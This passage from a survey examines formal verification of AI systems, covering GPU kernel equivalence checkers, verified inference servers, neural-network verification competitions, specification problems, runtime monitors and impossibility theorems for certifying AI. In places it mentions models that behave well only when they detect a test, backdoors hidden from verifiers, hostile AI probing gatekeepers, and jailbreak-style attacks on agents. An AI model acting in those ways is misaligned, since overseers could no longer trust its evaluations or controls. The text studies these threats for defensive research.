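Newer number formats make error bounds larger. NVIDIA added 8-bit floating-point numbers to its data-centre chips in 2022 and 4-bit ones in 2024. In one common 8-bit format u is 1/16, so for a sum of just 17 numbers the error bound is as large as the sum of their magnitudes. Chips usually avoid this by keeping running totals in a more precise format, but the specification then has to define that format too, and it can differ between chips. The definition of floating-point arithmetic had stayed the same for ten years when researchers verified the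 K5's division, whereas a team working on AI chips may have only two years before another format arrives.

### Proving that GPU kernels are equivalent

Driscoll and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by comparing kernels as if they used exact numbers. Their tool, Volta, applies translation validation to GPU code by running the original and optimised kernels with symbols as inputs and checking whether the resulting formulas are equal.

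Their main example is softmax, a step in language models that turns a list of scores into positive fractions adding up to 1. The simple version computes

e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

FlashAttention, a widely used fast method for computing attention, in effect subtracts the largest score M from every score first. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−M), so the value stays the same, and Volta can prove that it does.

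On a real chip, the two versions can behave differently. If one score is 100, e¹⁰⁰ is too large for the 32-bit format, so the simple version divides infinity by infinity, while FlashAttention's version works normally. Volta's proof is correct about the formulas, but relying on it to swap one kernel for the other could break the model.

Volta must also handle threads that can run in any order. It runs them in one fixed order and records which memory each thread reads and writes between synchronisation points. If one thread writes to a location that another uses in the same interval, Volta reports a data race. The team proved in the proof assistant Agda that if there are no races or deadlocks, every order leads to the same formula, so checking one order is enough.

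The tool verified kernels for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, and compared each pair of formulas in under three minutes. A language model wrote one of the convolution kernels, which ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

Volta rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they relied on groups of threads staying in step automatically, which later versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, no longer guarantee. The interface had changed under unchanged code, which a stable abstraction prevents.

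Volta has large gaps. It works only if all tensor sizes are known in advance, and it can't handle square roots, which many language models use to keep their internal values in a reasonable range. It checks one block of threads and assumes that the others behave the same way. It also treats conversion to a shorter number format as no change, so a kernel that wrongly rounded everything to 4 bits could pass. The Agda proof covers Volta's method but not the program that implements it, so Volta's results aren't machine-checked proofs in the strict sense.

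*RESOLVE* (2026) combines proofs with testing. AI agents write simpler, less parallel versions of both the fast kernel and a trusted reference. Tests check that the output of each simple version matches its original bit for bit, and a formal proof shows that the two simple versions are equivalent. The agents can write their proofs in Kuiper, a language based on F* that covers part of CUDA. This method can handle kernels too complicated to verify directly, but it still relies on tests of particular inputs to connect the proof to the fast kernel.

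Two more equivalence checkers, *Racer* (2026) and *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026), appeared that autumn. One reason for this work is probably that companies spend enormous sums running these kernels and increasingly let AI write them.

### The chip underneath

Volta checks code in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents. Its results therefore depend on NVIDIA's tools for turning PTX into machine instructions and on the chip itself. Outsiders can't verify either without a public description of what it is supposed to do.

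Chip makers could verify their designs, and they have verified arithmetic circuits for decades. AI may also greatly reduce the work of verifying whole designs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one formal-methods specialist, using AI agents on consumer subscriptions, took five weeks to build a stack from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The earlier verified stack built on Hunt's FM8502 took about five years. Some layers of the new stack are verified more strongly than others, and the paper doesn't claim that other people could repeat the result. Neither stack is much like a modern AI accelerator, where a proof would also have to cover memory shared by thousands of threads.

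### The inference server and the weights

An inference server receives users' requests, groups them into batches, runs the model and returns the answers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new project to build such a server with machine-checked guarantees. The project involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL and is funded by ARIA, a British government research agency. It focuses mainly on attacks that stop the service and failures that let customers sharing a GPU affect or spy on each other.

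Rounding is a problem here too. Some kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend slightly on how busy the server is. Few users would care, but a strict secrecy theorem would be false because one user's results would depend on other people's activity. Keystone's developers could fix the order of operations or prove a weaker theorem. Like the seL4 team, they have the advantage of designing the system they want to verify.

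The storage that protects the weights is probably the layer closest to being verifiable, because its main parts already exist in verified form. HACL* provides encryption, and seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine can isolate programs from each other. Someone would still have to connect these parts and prove that there is no other way to reach the weights.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a study on the security of the whole stack. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND examined whether formal methods "could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs".

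RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centres with only the features they need, using formal methods for the most critical components, and argues that existing technology is good enough to start. The data centres would also have fixed software, few outside connections and tightly restricted physical access. Fixed software would save developers from constantly updating proofs, but it would be a serious drawback for a company that releases new models every few months. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it wouldn't suit most other uses.

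Verification may also have to compete for attention with other safety work. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research directions in AI reliability and security by importance and tractability. They favoured practical evaluation and monitoring over theoretical work, and six of their top ten directions involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. They responded before AI greatly reduced the work needed to write proofs, so they might rate tractability differently now.

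### A verified stack can run a harmful model

If every layer of the software stack had a proof, together the proofs would establish roughly that, for given weights and a given input, the system computes the network's formula to within a stated error. They would not show whether the output is true, safe or wanted. If the weights produce instructions for a weapon, a fully verified stack will return those instructions, just as CompCert will correctly compile a program that uses the wrong formula.

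Verifying the stack could still make other safety work more reliable. Evaluators usually test a model on different machines from the ones that serve the public, which perhaps use faster kernels and a lower-precision number format. With a fixed order of operations and a proof for both systems, evaluators would know that the same weights and input give the same result on each. Any theorem about the trained weights also needs a proof of the system that runs them, because otherwise the chip may not be computing the formula the theorem describes.

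## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

A proof about a trained network has to start from its weights, which no engineer chose and come with no explanation. In other ways a network is easier to reason about than a kernel, because it is a fixed formula with no pointers or interrupts. Since 2017, tools have been able to prove facts about such formulas automatically if the network is small or the claim is narrow.

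### Input-output properties and local robustness

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of these claims. For a network f, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, the tool must show:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One of its properties is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Here P is a range of distances, angles and speeds, and Q rules out one of five possible answers.

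Local robustness has the same form. Suppose a classifier gives image x a score s(x, i) for each category i and picks the category with the highest score. If it puts a particular image x₀ in category c, it is locally robust within distance ε when:

for every x whose pixels each differ from x₀ by at most ε, s(x, c) > s(x, i) for every other category i

With ε = 2/255, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to two brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. This property matters because changes too small to notice can make accurate classifiers give wrong answers.

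Robustness is easy to specify because it only compares the network's output on an image with its output on slightly altered versions of that image. This also makes it a weak property. A network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust, and a proof for one photograph doesn't cover a different photograph.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of these tools were first built for networks that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

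y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The simplest way to find an upper bound on y is to track the range of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but loose, because the first ReLU reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, which can't both happen.

A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives:

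y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound improves because x₂ cancels, which the first method could not take into account. Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer. It is fast, but failing to prove a property this way doesn't show that the property is false.

To prove that y ≤ 2, a tool has to split the problem into cases:

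- If x₁ + x₂ < 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2, so y ≤ 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂. The line for the second still gives only y ≤ 3, so the tool splits again.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ < 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives exactly 2, so 2 is the true maximum. This procedure is called branch and bound. Two ReLUs have four combinations of cases, but the tool needed only three because it stopped work on the first branch as soon as the bound was good enough.

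### Why exact checking is hard

Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases to check. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Branch and bound usually avoids most of them, but there is good reason to think that no method can always do so.

The reason is that networks can encode logic puzzles. The 3-SAT problem is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If true is 1 and false is 0, then ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Adding x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x penalises values between 0 and 1, because this term is 0 at both ends and positive in between.

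A network that adds up all these terms can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. So a tool that could quickly decide, for any network, whether its output is always positive could also quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This is a statement about the worst case. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all of them.

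### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, which adapted a standard method for solving linear inequalities so that it could handle ReLUs. It let some ReLU equations be temporarily false, tried to repair them, and split into cases only when repairs kept failing. The researchers used it to check ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

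Verifiers have improved since then mainly by computing better bounds, using graphics processors. CROWN, published in 2018, works backwards from the output and replaces each nonlinear step with straight lines, as in the example above. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 never exceeds ReLU(z), so α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. β-CROWN also uses each branch's assumption, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, when computing bounds inside that branch. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition.

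It solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. For 47 of them, it found a counterexample, an input for which the network breaks the rule.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
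|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
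| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | about 10 minutes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% depends on which problems people submitted. Nearly a third were about the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. But the problems for CIFAR-100 and vision transformers left out images that plain CROWN could already handle, which lowered the share.

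A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how much the more elaborate methods add. It searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties.

Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems without a penalty for a wrong answer. A team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it over two months. So AI has reduced the work of building these tools too, but they still face the same explosion of cases.

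Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but they lose accuracy. Ordinary networks have for years exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. One network trained for verification classifies 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66% are classified correctly and robustly at ε = 2/255. At 8/255, a similar network gets 57% right, with proofs for 35%. A wider version of the 84% network was slightly more accurate, but 14% of its checks were still running after 1,000 seconds, compared with 7% for the original.

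### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to set how much each part of the input influences the others. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then uses softmax to turn the results into fractions.

Products are hard to bound tightly with a flat surface. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then q − k + 1 and k − q + 1 are both valid upper bounds on qk. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, which the second formula matches exactly, but the first gives 3. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combined the two formulas using a ReLU, so that existing methods for ReLUs could tighten the bound. They tested this on ten small models that classify the sentiment of text, and they describe transformer verification as still "at a very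 early stage".

Softmax is hard to verify because every score affects every fraction. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solved one part of the problem exactly. They find the smallest possible average of K fixed values, weighted by the softmax fractions, when each of the K scores can vary independently within a known range. At the minimum, every score is at one end of its range, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations. But the scores attached to the smallest values should be at their highest and the rest at their lowest, so after sorting the values, only K + 1 combinations need checking.

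This helped a lot on easy tasks. For a small model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the share of images with a proof rose from 20% to 78% at ε = 0.03. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In tests on artificial data, the share fell from 18% with 4 tokens (the pieces into which a transformer divides its input) to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32. On real images, more tokens didn't always lower the share, so the number of tokens can't be the only cause.

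Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method using only the ranges of the scores can do better. A better method has to use the connections between scores, just as accounting for the cancellation of x₂ improved the result in the hand-worked example.

The competition's vision transformers show how limited current tools are. They have two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The models classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

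For the sentence classifiers, a language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tool verifies only the tiny network that reads them, so the proofs don't involve transformers. One of these networks detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. To cover rewordings, the designers generated variations of a sentence and took the smallest box containing their 30-number versions. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording might fall outside it. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be points that don't correspond to any sentence.

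### Randomised smoothing

Another approach gives up certainty and makes no attempt to analyse the network's formula. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this method in 2019. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the top answer has probability at least p (above one half), then no change to the image shorter than R can alter the result, where:

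R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, if σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the network's top answer from a single other answer. If noisy copies of the image land on the top answer's side with probability p, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away, and moving the image that far makes the two answers equally likely.

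Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate therefore had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a distance of 0.5. This distance measures the total change across the image, and spreading it evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers would change each by about a third of one brightness level.

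The method works for a network of any size, since it uses only the network's outputs. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so a company would have to run its model many times for every answer. Gaussian noise also suits pixels better than words.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network solves its task by working out what its parts do. Bound propagation does not use such explanations. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to write proofs about accuracy over all possible inputs, a much broader claim than local robustness.

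"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" examines 151 very small transformers, each trained to find the largest number in a short list. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every list, but there are already 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. Shorter proofs use the fact that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can check small combinations of numbers instead of whole lists, and bound how much the rest of the list could affect the output.

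"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 proof strategies on small transformers. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but a more accurate explanation of the network gave a better guarantee for the same length. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. It looked like small random noise, but the proof had to assume the worst case, in which its effects all added up instead of partly cancelling, and these errors grew as they passed through the network. This problem would probably be worse in a large language model, where researchers can explain far less of what the weights do.

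*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a more realistic language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. The goal was to prove that the model's predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change very slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method succeeded on 20 of 50 samples.

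Those results fall short of proof, at least as tested. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the success rate was 54%, but some of the bounds were wrong. With a factor of 2, no bounds were wrong in 450 test cases. Unless someone proves that a factor of 2 is always enough, the method is still a form of testing with a formal component.

### When a "proved" answer is wrong

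Most verification tools reason about exact real numbers, but networks run in floating point, where rounding and the order of operations change results. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one group that found inputs that break a property in floating point after a tool had proved it for real numbers. Another group built networks with hidden backdoors that any tool that ignores rounding will miss.

Rounding can also lead tools to contradictory results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to obey the limits exactly and computed the outputs with one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not settle which answer is right.

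The tools have ordinary bugs as well. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for incorrect results or invalid counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one. An invalid counterexample is easier to catch than a false proof, because anyone can run the network on it. A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT, which ranked tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may use a much better method, or some of its reported proofs may be wrong. The benchmark can't show which, because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples.

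A separate proof checker would help catch a verifier's mistakes. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can produce proofs for such a checker, and researchers have written one that uses exact arithmetic, although it is slow. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require these proofs. For now, most "verified" networks lack the kind of machine-checked proof that CompCert and seL4 have.

### Why parameter counts mislead

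The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their current models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the competition.

Neither ratio measures the gap well. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16 and for lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with about 70,000 parameters. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most of the network's ReLUs don't need to be split into cases. Difficulty depends on how many nonlinear steps remain undecided, how loosely the tool has to bound them, and how many layers the resulting errors pass through.

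Memory is a more direct limit on size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools need all the weights and bounds to fit on one graphics processor. The most common processor in the competition had 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas a trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2,000 gigabytes before any bounds are stored. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted methods from model training to spread the work over several processors, which makes room for larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

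For language models, parameter counts probably understate the gap. The GPT-2 result concerns one token, but a model may generate thousands, each depending on those before it. The result also covers only tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, and a radius of 0.002 is probably too small to include even one other word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts, too many for any collection of proofs about individual prompts to cover a meaningful fraction.

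## Can the desired behaviour of a trained model be specified?

A verifier that could handle a trillion weights would still need a property to prove. Most proofs about a network f show that "if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", and somebody has to write P and Q. This was easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but it is much harder when the inputs are photographs or sentences.

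To specify that a network recognises pedestrians, someone would have to define which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has such a definition. It would have to settle whether to count a person in a wheelchair, a person on a poster, and a child whose head is just visible behind a parked car. Engineers train networks for this task because they can't write the rule down. They use photographs that people have labelled, but the labels give the right answer only for those photographs. Local robustness doesn't provide the missing definition, because it only compares the network's answers with each other.

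"Does no harm" is harder still to specify, because harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who types "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". The user could be a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. If a chatbot gives all three the same answer, only the thief's conversation is harmful, but no condition on the input and output alone can distinguish it from the other two.

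Specialists don't agree on a definition of safety either. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American workshop, records definitions ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care.

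### Applying the historical preconditions

In the earlier fields, nobody verified a realistic system without mature tools and a formal definition of the layer below it. A trained network meets the second condition better than most software because it is a fixed formula, although rounding complicates this. The tools are mature only for small networks and narrow claims. The biggest gap is the lack of a specification. Mike Dodds's complaint that most software has no specification applies even more strongly to a chatbot.

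Trained models also lack modules with contracts. The seL4 team could state what each function required and guaranteed. Training adjusts all of a network's layers together, so one layer's output has no agreed meaning that an engineer could rely on when reasoning about the next.

Retraining is also a problem because it can change every weight. Even small changes to seL4 sometimes needed a lot of new proof work, and engineers would have to restart any proof based on what particular weights do. They can rerun an automatic verifier with little extra work, but only if the specification doesn't mention the network's internals.

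### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which specifies what should happen in the world instead of what the network should output. They argue that tests can't rule out an attacker who is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, or a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Their approach has three parts, which an automatic emergency brake can illustrate.

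The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the brake, it would cover the car's speed, its grip on dry and wet roads, how pedestrians move and what the camera records in each situation. It can include probabilities.

The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It might limit the probability of hitting a pedestrian in an hour of driving, without mentioning pixels.

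The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Ideally it produces a machine-checked proof, but the proposal also allows weaker evidence, such as an estimate with a known margin of error.

This approach can make a vague demand precise. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and braking at 7.5 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop. If the network and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to react, the car travels another 6 metres before it starts to brake. So the network must notice anyone in the car's path by the time they are 21 metres away.

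On a wet road, where the brakes might be half as effective, the distance rises to 36 metres. A proof that assumed a dry road would still be mathematically valid, but it would not apply to a wet one.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

ARIA, the British agency that funds the Keystone inference server, built its Safeguarded AI programme around this approach. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

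The programme, which ends in late 2027, revised its plan in May 2026. Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

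ARIA is still pursuing world models. It is funding work on a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks. A specification in this language could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. People would still have to decide which outcomes count as harmful, and Ammann lists handling conflicting preferences as an open problem. The programme's first results will probably concern ordinary software, which is much easier to specify.

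### Verifying what the model writes

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed verifying what a model produces instead of the model itself. An untrusted model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody needs to know what the model's weights do or whether the model is deceptive. They also want hardware that runs only programs with such proofs.

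The first half of this proposal looks much more practical than it did in 2023, since agents have now written proofs about Signal and xv6. It works best where an ordinary program can replace the model. For example, researchers needed elaborate methods to prove how accurately small transformers find the largest number in a list, but one line of code does the same job and is easy to verify.

No one knows how to write such a program for recognising pedestrians or holding a conversation. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) predicts that conventional software, even if AI develops it, will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will still have to manage the risks of trained models. Restricting AI to building tools may not last either, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and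 carrying that action out.

### A simple monitor around an unverified controller

A third approach leaves the network unverified and proves something about a small program that can overrule it. Suppose a network controls a car's speed, and a monitor checks the situation every T seconds. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, v the car's speed, A its maximum acceleration and b its braking rate. The monitor leaves the network in control only if:

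d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

Otherwise it brakes until the car stops or the condition holds again. The first two terms add up to the furthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 15 metres per second, with ten checks per second, A = 3 m/s² and b = 7.5 m/s², the monitor takes over when the obstacle is about 17 metres away.

The proof uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car can still stop in time. If the network stays in control, the monitor's condition guarantees that the invariant will hold at the next check. If the monitor brakes, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount. So a car that starts far enough away never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it still holds after retraining.

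Control engineers call an expression that separates safe from unsafe states in this way a barrier function. Ammann includes barrier functions, both standard and learned by a neural network, among the forms of evidence that ARIA's tools should handle. Such evidence can be hard to find but much easier to check.

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a proof about part of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They assumed that aircraft follow the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. The same approach works for software agents. An operating system can stop an agent from changing files outside one folder, even if nobody understands why the agent tried to change them.

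The weak point is the value of d. If it comes from a radar with a known maximum error, the monitor can subtract that error. But if only the network can detect the obstacle, the guarantee depends on the network, which is unverified. *Science of Safe AI* identifies this lack of reliable information during operation as the main limit on monitoring.

Pedestrians also move. Someone standing on the pavement could step out too close to a car for it to stop in time, so a monitor that assumed the worst would hardly let the car drive through a town. Its designers have to assume something about how people behave, which means they need a world model after all.

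### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only the code. By one analysis, programming and software failures account for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

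Dickson also doubted that probabilistic guarantees would make the idea work. A guarantee that a DNA synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time is of little use. Guaranteeing a probability close to zero might require simulating human bodies in far more detail than anyone can.

Omohundro replied that engineers already have precise models, and that millions of bridges stand because people follow rules based on those models. A proof can confirm that a design obeys the rules. But the rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. Critics pointed out that someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and look for cases the rules don't cover. This objection is serious because Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against hostile AI.

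The dispute about DNA was partly a misunderstanding. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro were asking for a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro described something much simpler, a machine that makes only sequences an authority has digitally signed. This seems achievable, because cryptographers know how to specify and verify signatures. But the authority would still have to decide which sequences to sign, and verifying the machine is a much weaker result than proving that an AI will never invent a biological weapon, which Tegmark and Omohundro had also discussed.

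Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that world models move the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In the braking example, the specification no longer has to define "pedestrian", but the camera model does, since it has to describe every image that a person 21 metres away could produce.

The best reply is that other people can test a written model. The xv6 team compared its model of RISC-V with a real circuit board, and engineers can compare a braking model with real cars. This reply is convincing for processors and brakes, but much less so for models of how people dress, move and try to deceive a machine.

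### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that certifying advanced AI is impossible even in principle. A common starting point is Rice's theorem of 1953. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this to an AI that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself. It proves that no general algorithm can tell from such a system's current safety certificate whether its next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts, however, that people may be able to certify one fixed system at one moment.

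Rice's theorem also rules out an algorithm that could verify every compiler or every kernel. CompCert and seL4 could still be verified because their developers each needed a proof about only one program, and could change that program when they couldn't complete the proof. The Hyperkernel team made this kind of change when it removed loops of unknown length. CompCert can even compile programs that nobody can analyse. It doesn't have to determine whether a source program will stop, because its theorem guarantees only that the compiled program will do the same. seL4's developers prove new versions as they make them, and people could similarly require a proof with each change an AI makes to itself.

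*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides whether AI-written programs may run. The programs can express any computation and may run forever, and every decision needs evidence that a computer can check. Under these assumptions, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the program until the violation happens. But no method can confirm compliance for every program that never violates the prohibition.

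For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Another program could look up the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and do the opposite.

A time limit makes the question decidable, but a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program. In practice, a checker can avoid this delay by rejecting some safe programs, as Linux's checker for BPF programs does. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work if a checkable list contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. In a test with 2.2 million random programs, 128 steps were enough to expose every program known to be unsafe. A hostile AI wouldn't write random programs, but if the gatekeeper rejected every program without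 a proof of safety, the AI would gain nothing by writing one that can't be proved safe.

Vassilev's theorem has attracted more attention. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The paper proves a narrower result about statements such as "no program of a million bits or fewer prints the prompt x".

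Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt, that no program shorter than a million bits prints it. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one for a statement of this kind, and print the prompt. That program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write, so it would be far shorter than a million bits, contradicting the statement. The checker therefore can't prove any statement of this kind once the number is large enough, although many of them are true.

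But a guardrail only has to block harmful prompts. It doesn't have to prove how long a program must be to print a prompt. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would block all the harmful ones, though it would be useless. Vassilev also cites tests in which attacks on AI agents almost always worked. Those tests are a better reason than the theorem to follow NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks and plan for some to succeed.

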